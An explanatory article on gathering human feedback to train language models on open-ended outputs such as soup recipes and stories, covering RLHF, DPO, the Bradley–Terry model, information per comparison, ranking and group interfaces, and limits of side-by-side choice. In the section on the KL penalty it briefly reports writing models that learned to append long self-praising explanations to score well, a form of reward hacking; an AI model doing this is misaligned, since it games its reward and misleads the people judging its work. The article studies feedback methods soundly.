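# Collecting Feedback on AI Outputs with Many Valid Answers, and the Limits of Side-by-Side Choice

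## Why a recipe or a story has no simple reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further on feedback. The model produces an output, a person or a program judges it, and training makes outputs like the favoured ones more likely. Developers usually convert the judgement into a number, called the reward. A short program can calculate the reward for some requests, but not for a soup recipe, a short story or a screen layout, so developers ask people to judge those. These outputs are artefacts, meaning finished things that somebody intends to use. Developers usually collect judgements of artefacts through side-by-side choice, in which a person sees two artefacts and picks the better one.

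### Tasks with a check and tasks without

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples of tasks that a program can check. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a program can extract the final answer from the reply, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. If the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program can run the function on a few inputs and check the outputs (input 10 should give 55). Training a model by trial and error with rewards of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, credit this method with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use.

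A Fibonacci function can be written correctly in many ways, and the tests accept all of them, so a task can have many right answers and still be checkable. But recipes have no test that separates the good ones from the bad. A program can confirm that a soup recipe contains lentils, leaves out nuts and lists steps that add up to 45 minutes, but a recipe that meets all these requirements can still make a dull soup.

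Lambert also prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got from two chatbots in February 2025, and asks which is better. He contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a clear right answer. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a spectrum that runs from mathematics and code, through questions with loosely structured answers, to creative writing and long conversations. Zhao and his co-authors put trip planning among the tasks that need human judgement, because a trip can succeed to varying degrees.

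Requests without a single right answer are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 37,426 real chatbot queries, and it classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. That is about three open-ended queries for every closed one, but the sample included only short, single-turn queries in English. Including long coding sessions would probably lower the ratio.

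### Eight lentil soups

Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe. The model can write eight plausible ones, including red lentils with cumin and lemon, green lentils with bacon, and a version with coconut milk. Each takes 45 minutes to cook, so one cook would need six hours to make them all one after another. Four difficulties make it hard to decide which recipe training should favour, and they should be considered separately because they call for different remedies.

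Several recipes may be equally good. A person who must pick between two equally good recipes chooses at random, and the choice is then recorded as a preference the person didn't have.

Quality also has several dimensions. One soup tastes better, another costs half as much, and a third has instructions that a beginner can follow. If a rater only picks a favorite, the choice doesn't show which of these differences decided it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, says that two-way choices in general become ambiguous as soon as attributes trade off against each other.

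People's tastes also differ, which is easy to confuse with equal quality because both produce split votes. If 13 of 25 people choose the cumin soup and 12 the coconut one, all 25 may have been nearly indifferent, or two groups may have firm and opposite tastes. Jiang and colleagues collected judgements from 25 people on each of their examples and found frequent disagreement. Methods that assume one shared standard of quality work less well in such cases. The same study found that automatic judges, including models trained on human preferences, tracked human ratings less closely on answers where tastes diverged, even when overall quality was comparable.

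Last, the quality of an output may become clear only when someone uses it. An experienced cook can guess from reading a soup recipe whether the lentils will soften in the stated time or the lemon will overpower the cumin, but a beginner mostly cannot.

Stories share the first three difficulties. The fourth mostly does not apply, because reading a story is using it, although a rater who only skims the opening of a long story has not really tried it. Screen designs have all four difficulties. Two layouts may serve equally well, a dense screen trades clarity for speed, novices and experts want different things, and a screen that looks clean in a picture may still make a button that people need hard to find. Unlike cooks, designers can count how many users complete a task, which is a partial check but does not measure whether anyone liked the screen.

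### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns side-by-side choices into a reward. In the form that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and that Lambert treats as the standard recipe, the developer begins with a model that already follows instructions. For the soup, the procedure then runs like this:

1. The model writes two recipes for the same request.
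2. A person reads both and picks one. The resulting record is a preference pair: the request, the two recipes and a mark on the preferred one.
3. From many such pairs the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single score instead of more text. Fitting adjusts it until chosen recipes tend to score higher than rejected ones.
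4. The language model writes fresh recipes, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

In the final stage of training, the reward model scores outputs in place of people, so a limited number of human choices can guide a much larger amount of training. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

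The substitution has a cost. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model under pressure to score well will drift towards whatever the approximation gets wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols, training maximises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. The penalty reduces the problem without removing it: Jia and colleagues report writing models that learned to append long explanations of how well they had met the request.

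Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It takes the same preference pairs and adjusts the language model itself, so that the chosen recipe gains probability relative to the rejected one. The comparison is always with the starting model. In effect each recipe has an implied score,

score = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

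and training widens the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and the rejected recipe. Lambert describes DPO as much simpler and cheaper to run, with a possibly lower ceiling, since in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs and never scores fresh outputs. For a person collecting feedback the difference matters less than it may seem. If a rater could not tell from the page that one soup would come out watery, that fact is missing from the preference pair, and neither route can recover it.

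Developers also mix the two kinds of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general requests.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Fitting a reward model requires some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a statistics paper of 1952. If artefact A has score r_A and artefact B has score r_B, then

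P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Say the cumin soup scores 3 and the coconut soup 2. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is 0.73. With a score difference of 1, people should choose the cumin soup 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would predict the same choices as 3 and 2. Chess ratings work the same way.

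When the scores are fitted, each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the current scores gave to that choice. If the cumin soup's score is 1 higher than the coconut soup's, a vote for the cumin soup adds 0.31 and a vote for the coconut soup adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty, and the votes that were given the lowest probability have the largest effect.

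The difference between two scores is closer to a measure of how predictable the choice is than of how much better one option is. If every taster finds the cumin soup very slightly better and always picks it, the fitted gap grows very large. If half the tasters love one soup and dislike the other, and the other half feel the opposite, the gap is zero. More comparisons may not help, and Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, a model can fall well short of the best one attainable.

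The formula also forces all options into a single order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. The example doesn't establish how often real preferences form cycles, but it is easy to imagine one when people judge by several criteria. A cook might choose the first soup over the second for taste, the second over the third for price, and the third over the first because it leaves fewer pans to wash.

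### Why the field adopted comparisons

A side-by-side choice is ordinal feedback, which only ranks the outputs. Cardinal feedback also shows how much better one output is, on a scale whose differences can be compared. A rating from 1 to 5 is meant to be cardinal, but it is cardinal only if the step from 2 to 3 means as much to the rater as the step from 4 to 5.

In theory, cardinal feedback (scores) should be better than ordinal feedback (an order), because an order can be derived from scores but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk with 100 participants each. They randomly assigned participants either to type in a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the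 typed numbers into orders and counted the mistakes.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
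| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing two things produced fewer errors and took less time than scoring them in every task. The researchers think this is because comparing is a different and easier mental act than scoring each one and subtracting. Comparing also avoids the problems that arise when some raters are more generous or harsher than others, or when a rater's standards slip during the afternoon.

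The table is weaker evidence for using comparisons on recipes than on city distances. Five of the tasks had a true answer, but the taglines and the search results had none, so "error" there means disagreement among participants. Rating taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is the task most like judging a recipe, and comparing lowered disagreement on it by only two percentage points, though it saved about a quarter of the time. Shah and colleagues did not recommend comparisons for every task. One comparison carries at most one bit of information, so it has to be much less noisy than a score to be worth more. Before choosing a method, they advised collecting a small sample both ways on items with known answers, but this is hard to do for soup because no known answers exist.

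Another weakness of rating scales is that raters may mostly use the two extremes. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask research questions, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. After a quarter of the work, more than 85% of the scores were a 1 or a 5. The questions may really have been either excellent or terrible, but the five-point scale still provided little more information than a yes or no would have.

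*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into modern AI training. It began with tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula, such as having a robot scramble an egg. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped it. The researchers found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people than absolute scores and just as useful for learning. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the people giving feedback only had to recognise. The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that one in ten was random, so even when one clip scored far higher than the other, the predicted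 chance that a person would choose it was only 95%.

According to Lambert, comparisons remain the common practice, and developers mostly keep ratings as supplementary data. But the conditions in 2017 suited the method. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, people typically took three to five seconds to answer, and the clip showed the behaviour they were judging. One cook needs 90 minutes to prepare two lentil soups for a fair comparison, so a rater who answers in five seconds has compared only the text of the recipes.

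## Choosing between two options, many options or parts of a text

A side-by-side choice between two outputs gives at most one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, however long the outputs took to produce. A rater can give more information per answer by picking the best of four outputs, ranking all four or judging whole groups at once. Whether that also gives more information per hour depends on how much time goes into producing the outputs, reading them and deciding between them.

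### How much one choice can carry

Only a rater who never errs reaches the one-bit ceiling. Suppose that before the tasting either soup was equally likely to be the better one, and that the rater picks the better one with probability p. The choice then carries

information in bits = 1 + p × log2(p) + (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

| Chance of picking the better one | Bits per choice | Choices worth one perfect choice |
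|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Each choice by a rater who is right 75% of the time carries less than a fifth of a bit, even though 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% multiplies the information per choice by more than six, and few projects can afford six times as many raters. The formula also holds only if raters' mistakes are independent. If every rater misses that a recipe has too little water for its lentils, using 34 raters won't correct the mistake.

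The same counting gives a minimum number of comparisons for longer tasks. Eight recipes have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Fifteen yes/no answers can distinguish only 2^15 = 32,768 cases, so a full ranking needs at least 16 comparisons. Finding only the best recipe takes seven, because each comparison eliminates one recipe and seven must be eliminated. Comparing every pair takes 28. These minimums assume perfect answers, and with real raters, comparisons need to be repeated.

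### Dividing by the cost of trying

When someone has to cook each soup, the number of soups limits how much feedback a taster can give. Picking the best of K soups gives at most log2(K) bits of information, and ranking all K gives at most log2(K!) bits. Dividing either limit by K gives the maximum average number of bits per soup.

| Soups tried (K) | Picking the best, bits per soup | Ranking them all, bits per soup |
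|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.91 |

Cooking four soups at 45 minutes each takes three hours. Picking the best one gives at most 2 bits of information, while ranking all four gives at most 4.6 and adds only a few minutes of tasting. Once the soups are cooked, it is therefore better to ask for a ranking. Picking one winner from eight soups gives the fewest bits per hour in the table, because the taster has tried the other seven but hasn't reported how they compare with each other.

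These figures are upper limits. A ranking provides log2(K!) bits only if every order was equally likely beforehand and the taster makes no mistakes. Tasters can probably name the best and worst of eight soups fairly reliably, but they put the middle ones in a nearly random order, and their palates tire as the session goes on.

Keeping the current favourite as one side of every comparison takes fewer soups per choice than using separate pairs. After the first pair, each choice needs only one new soup, so it can provide up to 1 bit per new soup instead of 0.5. Choices provide less information as the favourite improves. If eight recipes come up in random order, the second has an even chance of beating the first, but the eighth has only a one-in-eight chance of beating the best of the previous seven, and its result carries about 0.54 bits on average. The average over all eight soups is 0.65 bits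 per soup, which is better than separate pairs but well below a full ranking. The favourite must also remain available for comparison. A story or a screen design keeps indefinitely, but the cook has to reheat the soup, which changes it slightly, or make it again.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a program that pairs a leading candidate with a rival, which is either another strong candidate or the one whose result against the leader is hardest to predict. On a mathematical test problem, an equal mix of these two ways of choosing the rival needed the fewest comparisons.

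### Ranked lists, and the time raters spend

The simplest way to train on a ranking is to break it into preference pairs. A ranking of four recipes gives six pairs, and a ranking of eight gives 28. Those 28 pairs all come from one ranking, which contains at most 15.3 bits of information, so they are not 28 separate judgements. A taster who wrongly ranks the best recipe last gets seven of the pairs wrong.

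The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, handles the list as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of picks: the best of all the recipes, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick has probability

P(recipe i picked) = exp(r_i) / (sum of exp(r_j) over the recipes still in the set)

If four soups score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring soup ranks first 64% of the time. If so, the second-highest ranks next 67% of the time, and if that also happens, the third ranks above the last 73% of the time. Multiplying the three gives a 31% chance of the exact order. With only two soups, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

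*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this model to compare formats by time as well as by number of answers. The task was to teach a program whether words have positive or negative connotations. Raters could label one word, pick the most positive word from a set and label it, or rank the whole set and mark where the positive words ended. The researchers timed people recruited online, then simulated the learning with artificial raters whose answers came from existing human scores. The last column of the table below is the product of the two before it.

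| Format | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick from four and label | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking four words cut the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, a slightly smaller time saving than picking gave. Each extra word added 0.6 seconds to a pick and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. In estimated bits per second, picking was most efficient with three words, while ranking kept improving up to ten, the largest set considered. With different assumed response times, picking from two words was best. The advantage of longer lists therefore depends on the interface and the material, and anyone collecting feedback should time a few dozen answers in each format before choosing one.

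Longer material takes more time to read, which can reduce the speed advantage of comparing over rating. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, comparing was faster on every task. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found the same for paintings, with 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 per rating. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage when eight people judged captions. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading, and a comparison required roughly twice as much reading.

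Comparisons can also take a long time in total, even if each one is quick. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged paintings both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. Their median times did not differ much, at 12 to 46 seconds per rating and 21 to 28 seconds per pair. But the ratings took about 7 expert-hours in total and the pairs about 108, mainly because there were many more pairs to judge.

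Once raters have read two long texts, answering a second question about them takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and only 36 seconds more when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

### Comparing groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets raters judge many short clips of simulated robots in one decision. A program first clusters the clips by similarity of movement and draws the clusters as a ring-shaped chart, with single clips on the inside and progressively larger groups towards the outside. The rater clicks two groups, watches their clips side by side, removes or moves any clip that doesn't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.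 Coloured lines across the chart mark comparisons already made, and grey lines mark suggested new ones, where the predictions of three separately trained reward models differ.

Each decision then becomes several preference pairs. A group of five against a group of three could give 15 pairs, but the program samples only five, the size of the larger group. When the researchers used all the pairs, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

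Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested the interface. Each gave feedback to teach a one-legged robot to move right, spending 21 minutes with the interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, but this figure counts the generated pairs, so they did not necessarily make decisions 86.7% faster. The researchers could check the error rate because the task had a known score. It was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs.

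The robots trained on group feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. With ten participants, the difference was not statistically significant. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish research centre FCAI, reports it as a 60% improvement but also mentions the small number of test subjects. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding.

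A simulation by the same researchers helps explain the gain. With artificial raters on six robot tasks, the interactive group method earned 69% more reward than pairs on a normalised scale. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, automatically chosen groups did worse than pairs. Groups that the artificial rater chose to cover the range from bad behaviour to good still did better than pairs, but not significantly. The benefit thus seems to come from having more preferences and choosing comparisons well, rather than from grouping alone. However, the artificial rater chose its groups by looking at the true rewards, which no human rater can do.

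A chart of 100 draft soup recipes, clustered by ingredients and method, would let a cook reject every recipe that needs a pressure cooker at once, without cooking any of them. Tasting each remaining soup would still take as much work. Judging a whole group also misjudges its exceptions, such as the one good coconut soup in a cluster the cook dislikes. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 items per round, but they used clips, which people can take in at a glance, unlike stories.

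### Close calls and hidden differences

In any format, some comparisons split raters almost evenly, and one cause is that the outputs hardly differ. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had two language models answer each request several times and measured how easily the two sets of answers could be told apart. Human and automatic raters were more consistent on requests where the sets were easy to distinguish. Collectors can therefore save effort by dropping pairs that are nearly the same.

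An even split can also hide a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A recipe may contain a mistake in step 7 that ruins the soup, and a rater who skims both recipes may choose the one with the friendlier introduction. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

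where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The default covers habits such as preferring the first option or the familiar format, and attention measures how strongly the real difference affects the choice. Bradley–Terry is the case with a default of 0 and an attention of 1.

Suppose the default is 0. If raters pay full attention, a difference in value of 0.2 gives log-odds of 0.2, so 55% of them choose A. A difference of 4 with an attention of 0.05 also gives 55%. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults, no matter how many choices a developer collects. When attention is low, the number of choices needed to find out which option is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number. At zero attention, the split is even and the votes carry no information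 about quality.

Uneven attention can also rank the wrong artefact first. Xing's example, converted into votes, has three soups, of which the first is best and the third is worst. The first beats each of the others only 60 times out of 100, because its merits are hard to notice. The second beats the third 88 times out of 100, because the third has a fault that is obvious next to the second. The majority prefers the better soup in every pair, but the second soup has 128 wins in total and the first has 120, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes ranks the second soup first.

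Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Excluding ties (31% of the votes) and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cyclic patterns, which no single list of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The effect is real but small, since the best single list of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Limited attention could explain the cycles, but so could pooling people with different tastes or requests of different kinds.

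Collectors should investigate an even split before treating it as a tie. They can easily give a few raters more time or point out where the two recipes differ. If the votes then shift toward one recipe, the difference was hard to notice, and more votes from hurried raters would not have revealed it.

### Breaking a text into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that makes such differences easier to see. GPT-4 splits both answers into claims, short sentences with one piece of information each. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. The rater can sort the claims by relevance and can still read the full texts.

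The researchers tested it with 160 people recruited online, who each made five comparisons with the interface and five with plain text. Accuracy meant agreement with earlier raters, whose choices were recorded in a public dataset of human preferences. Accuracy rose from 61.6% with plain text to 66.3% with the interface. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons with the interface took 18 seconds longer on average.

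By the formula for bits, a gain of under five points doubles the information in each choice, from 0.039 to 0.078 bits. By that calculation, taking the extra 18 seconds yields more information per second whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds, as it usually will with long texts.

In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the complete interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the grey shading. The differences are small, but they suggest that using shading to direct people to the relevant claims helped more than using lines to match the claims up. The shading is also riskier, because a model's selection of relevant claims influences what raters read. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims and never read the text as a whole.

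Shi and colleagues say that the interface does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, which rules out most of what matters in a story. They also removed requests that needed specialist knowledge, and they counted cooking recipes among these. Splitting a soup recipe into claims would probably still help a rater notice that one version uses half as much water, though it would not show how either version tastes.

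A collector can also ask for a separate choice on each criterion. People comparing two soups, for example, could choose one for taste and the other for price. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of public involvement in the design of public space, 18 people compared pairs of images on separate criteria, using a slider that also recorded how strongly they preferred one image. Showing all six criteria at once tired them and made the interface harder to use, so the researchers showed three chosen at random for each pair, which still covers every criterion over many pairs.

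### Judging together and judging alone

Side-by-side choice has another limit, which remains even when raters pay more attention. Raters see two outputs together, but users typically see only one. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the neat one ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until you see a dictionary with 20,000.

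Neither way of judging is always right. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a post on an economics blog, points out that the larger dictionary may be worse for most purposes because it is heavier and slower to search. Its author would still rather see both dictionaries, and an experiment in Hsee (1998) supports that preference. People who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued the one with 24 intact pieces more than the one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so it was worth at least as much, and people who saw both sets recognised this.

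The size of the effect varies. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated another of Hsee's studies with 896 people, who proposed salaries for two programmers, one with more experience and the other with better grades. When people judged the programmers separately, they proposed about $10,000 more for the one with better grades. When they judged them together, they proposed nearly the same salary for both, so the preference did not reverse. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* found a reversal in a study of 273 people deciding whether to buy sweets from students raising money. When people saw both students, they were more willing to buy from the one further from the goal (5.90 against 4.73 on the rating scale). When they saw only one, they were slightly more willing to buy if that student was closer to the goal (5.78 against 5.33).

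Comparison brings out small differences whether or not they matter. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), one participant gave three sensations on the skin the same score of −3, then put them in a clear order after comparing them in pairs, which seems a real gain in detail. The effect was less welcome in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI models that judge recorded speech. When one model scored recordings separately, added silence left about 85% of the scores unchanged, but when it compared them in pairs, it chose the recording with added silence only 7% of the time. A listener who heard only one recording might never notice the silence, but a developer who trained a system on those pairs would teach it to avoid silence. Several of the models also favoured a recording because of its position, so the researchers presented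 every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

People also seem to reason differently when they compare. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews research in which people who judged options jointly took longer and relied more on quantities and less on feelings. This may suit a choice between two database designs better than a choice between two dinners. Someone comparing recipes may count ingredients, and someone comparing spoonfuls of two soups may favour the saltier one, even if a whole bowl of it would be too salty.

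A practical compromise is to compare versions side by side while developing a recipe, then give each of the leading versions to a separate group of people. If the winner's advantage disappears, it probably came from a contrast that ordinary users will never experience. This check needs more people than a direct comparison because differences between the groups add noise.

| Format | Most information per answer | Main cost | Suitable use |
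|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1 bit | Two artefacts to make or read | Short texts or images with visible differences |
| New version against the favourite | 1 bit, less as the favourite improves | One new artefact, if the favourite keeps | Improving a recipe or screen step by step |
| Best of K | log2(K) bits; 2 for four | K artefacts, but little deciding time | Finding a winner among items that are quick to read |
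| Full ranking of K | log2(K!) bits; 4.6 for four | K artefacts and more deciding time | Small sets of artefacts that are expensive to make |
| Group against group | 1 bit, plus any sorting the rater does | Building and learning the interface; mental effort | Up to about 200 items that people can judge at a glance |
| Choice with texts split into claims | 1 bit, with fewer errors | 18 seconds more per choice in the test by Shi and colleagues | Long factual or practical answers |
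| One artefact per person | Depends on the rating scale | More people | Checking that a difference matters in ordinary use |

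## Recording how much better, not only which is better

A full ranking of four soups contains more information than a single choice, but it doesn't show how far ahead of the runner-up the winner is. Two papers from 2025 prove that training can go wrong without this information, even when the developer has unlimited comparisons and the raters never make a mistake.

### Same choices, different best model

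Suppose a recipe model receives only two requests, one for a quick weekday soup and one for a dinner-party soup. Training can improve its recipe for either soup, but not for both. Two developers taste all the soups and agree on which is better for each request. One sells an app to busy parents and values the weekday improvement five times as much as the party improvement. The other runs a website for people who entertain, and he values them the other way round.

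She should pick the weekday version and he should pick the party version. But their recorded comparisons are identical, so a training procedure that uses only comparisons must give them both the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons would not help, because the two developers would agree on those too. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this argument in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to prove that no procedure that uses only comparisons can always select the best available model.

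The proof depends on the trade-off. If one version wrote the better soup recipe for both requests, comparisons would be enough to find it. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the penalty on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The average penalty fell, but for 27 of the comparisons it was higher at the end than at the start.

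The proof also assumes that the developer can rank any two models without cycles, and that the value they place on one answer doesn't depend on the answers to other requests. It doesn't require raters to disagree about any soup. It shows that training can select the wrong model, but not how often this happens or how much worse that model is.

### A good recipe that never comes first

Zhao and colleagues quantify the possible loss. Their argument begins with a small example, restated here with soup. Three cooks ask a model for a lentil soup recipe. Two have red lentils, which soften quickly, and one has green lentils, which take longer. The model can't tell from the requests who has which, so it must use one strategy for all three. It can give the timing for red lentils (A), give the timing for green lentils (B), or tell the cook to simmer the soup and test a lentil every few minutes until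 it is soft (C).

| Strategy | Red-lentil cook | Other red-lentil cook | Green-lentil cook | Rank points | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red-lentil timing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B: green-lentil timing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C: simmer and test | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |

Each cook's favourite gets 2 rank points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. Strategy A has the most points, but C gives the cooks the most value, because for every cook it is nearly as good as the best option and it never fails. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to counting rank points like this, so RLHF would train the model to use A.

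If C is worth 0.1 to each cook instead of 0.9, the rankings stay the same, but C's total value falls to 0.3, the lowest of the three. C is the best strategy whenever it is worth more than two thirds to each cook, and no number of comparisons can show whether it is worth that much.

The general result is that for every starting model and every training procedure that uses only comparisons, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. If the number of strategies quadruples, the guaranteed worst-case shortfall doubles. The proof treats requests as voters and strategies as candidates, and draws on research into how far an election's result can fall short of the outcome that would benefit voters most.

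The theorem assumes that training only redirects requests among strategies the model has already learned. It also assumes that the possible requests far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw between requests, that the value of an answer is a number, and that the aim is the highest average value. Most importantly, the theorem describes the worst case and leaves a constant unspecified, so nobody can use it to calculate how much a particular recipe model has lost.

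There is some evidence that careful strategies like C do lose comparisons. Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they recheck or redo a step. This wastes effort on many problems but prevents mistakes on others. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model used in place of a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. A person comparing recipes on the page might likewise find "test a lentil every few minutes" fussy.

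### What raters' mistakes can reveal

Real raters make mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses these to estimate how much better one output is than another, because a more lopsided vote implies a larger score gap. Earlier papers had proved that unlimited comparisons reveal the values when the formula is exactly right.

Zhao and colleagues answer that the formula is mostly impossible to verify and that the method fails under a slightly different one. Suppose the chance of choosing one of two soups is its value divided by their combined value. Soups worth 0.8 and 0.4 then split the votes two to one, and so do soups worth 0.02 and 0.01, although the first difference is 40 times as large. Under this rule, the worst-case shortfall grows with the number of strategies rather than with its square root.

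Requests can also differ in how much noise they produce. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the formula as

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp((r_B − r_A) / q))

where q is large for requests that leave raters unsure, such as a vague one. Doubling both the score gap and q leaves every probability unchanged, so the votes cannot separate a small difference on a clear request from a large difference on a vague one.

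Near-unanimous votes also don't show how much is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the formula gives correcting a spelling mistake the same importance as correcting dangerous health advice, because almost all raters prefer the corrected answer in both cases. They add that most datasets compare each pair only once, so there are no voting shares to work from.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several remedies, one of which is to have raters declare a tie unless one option is clearly better. This supplies some of the missing information. In the soup example, both red-lentil cooks would call A and C a tie, and the green-lentil cook would call B and C a tie. If tied strategies share their points, C gets 4.5, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so C, the best strategy, wins. This works only where a coarse idea of success is good enough. More generally, they suggest adding a few cardinal judgements,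 such as flagging especially bad answers or recording how strong a preference is. The number of these judgements needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal judgements by asking raters to pick the better of two chatbot answers and type in the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Unlike points on a rating scale, sums of money have meaningful sizes, so $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

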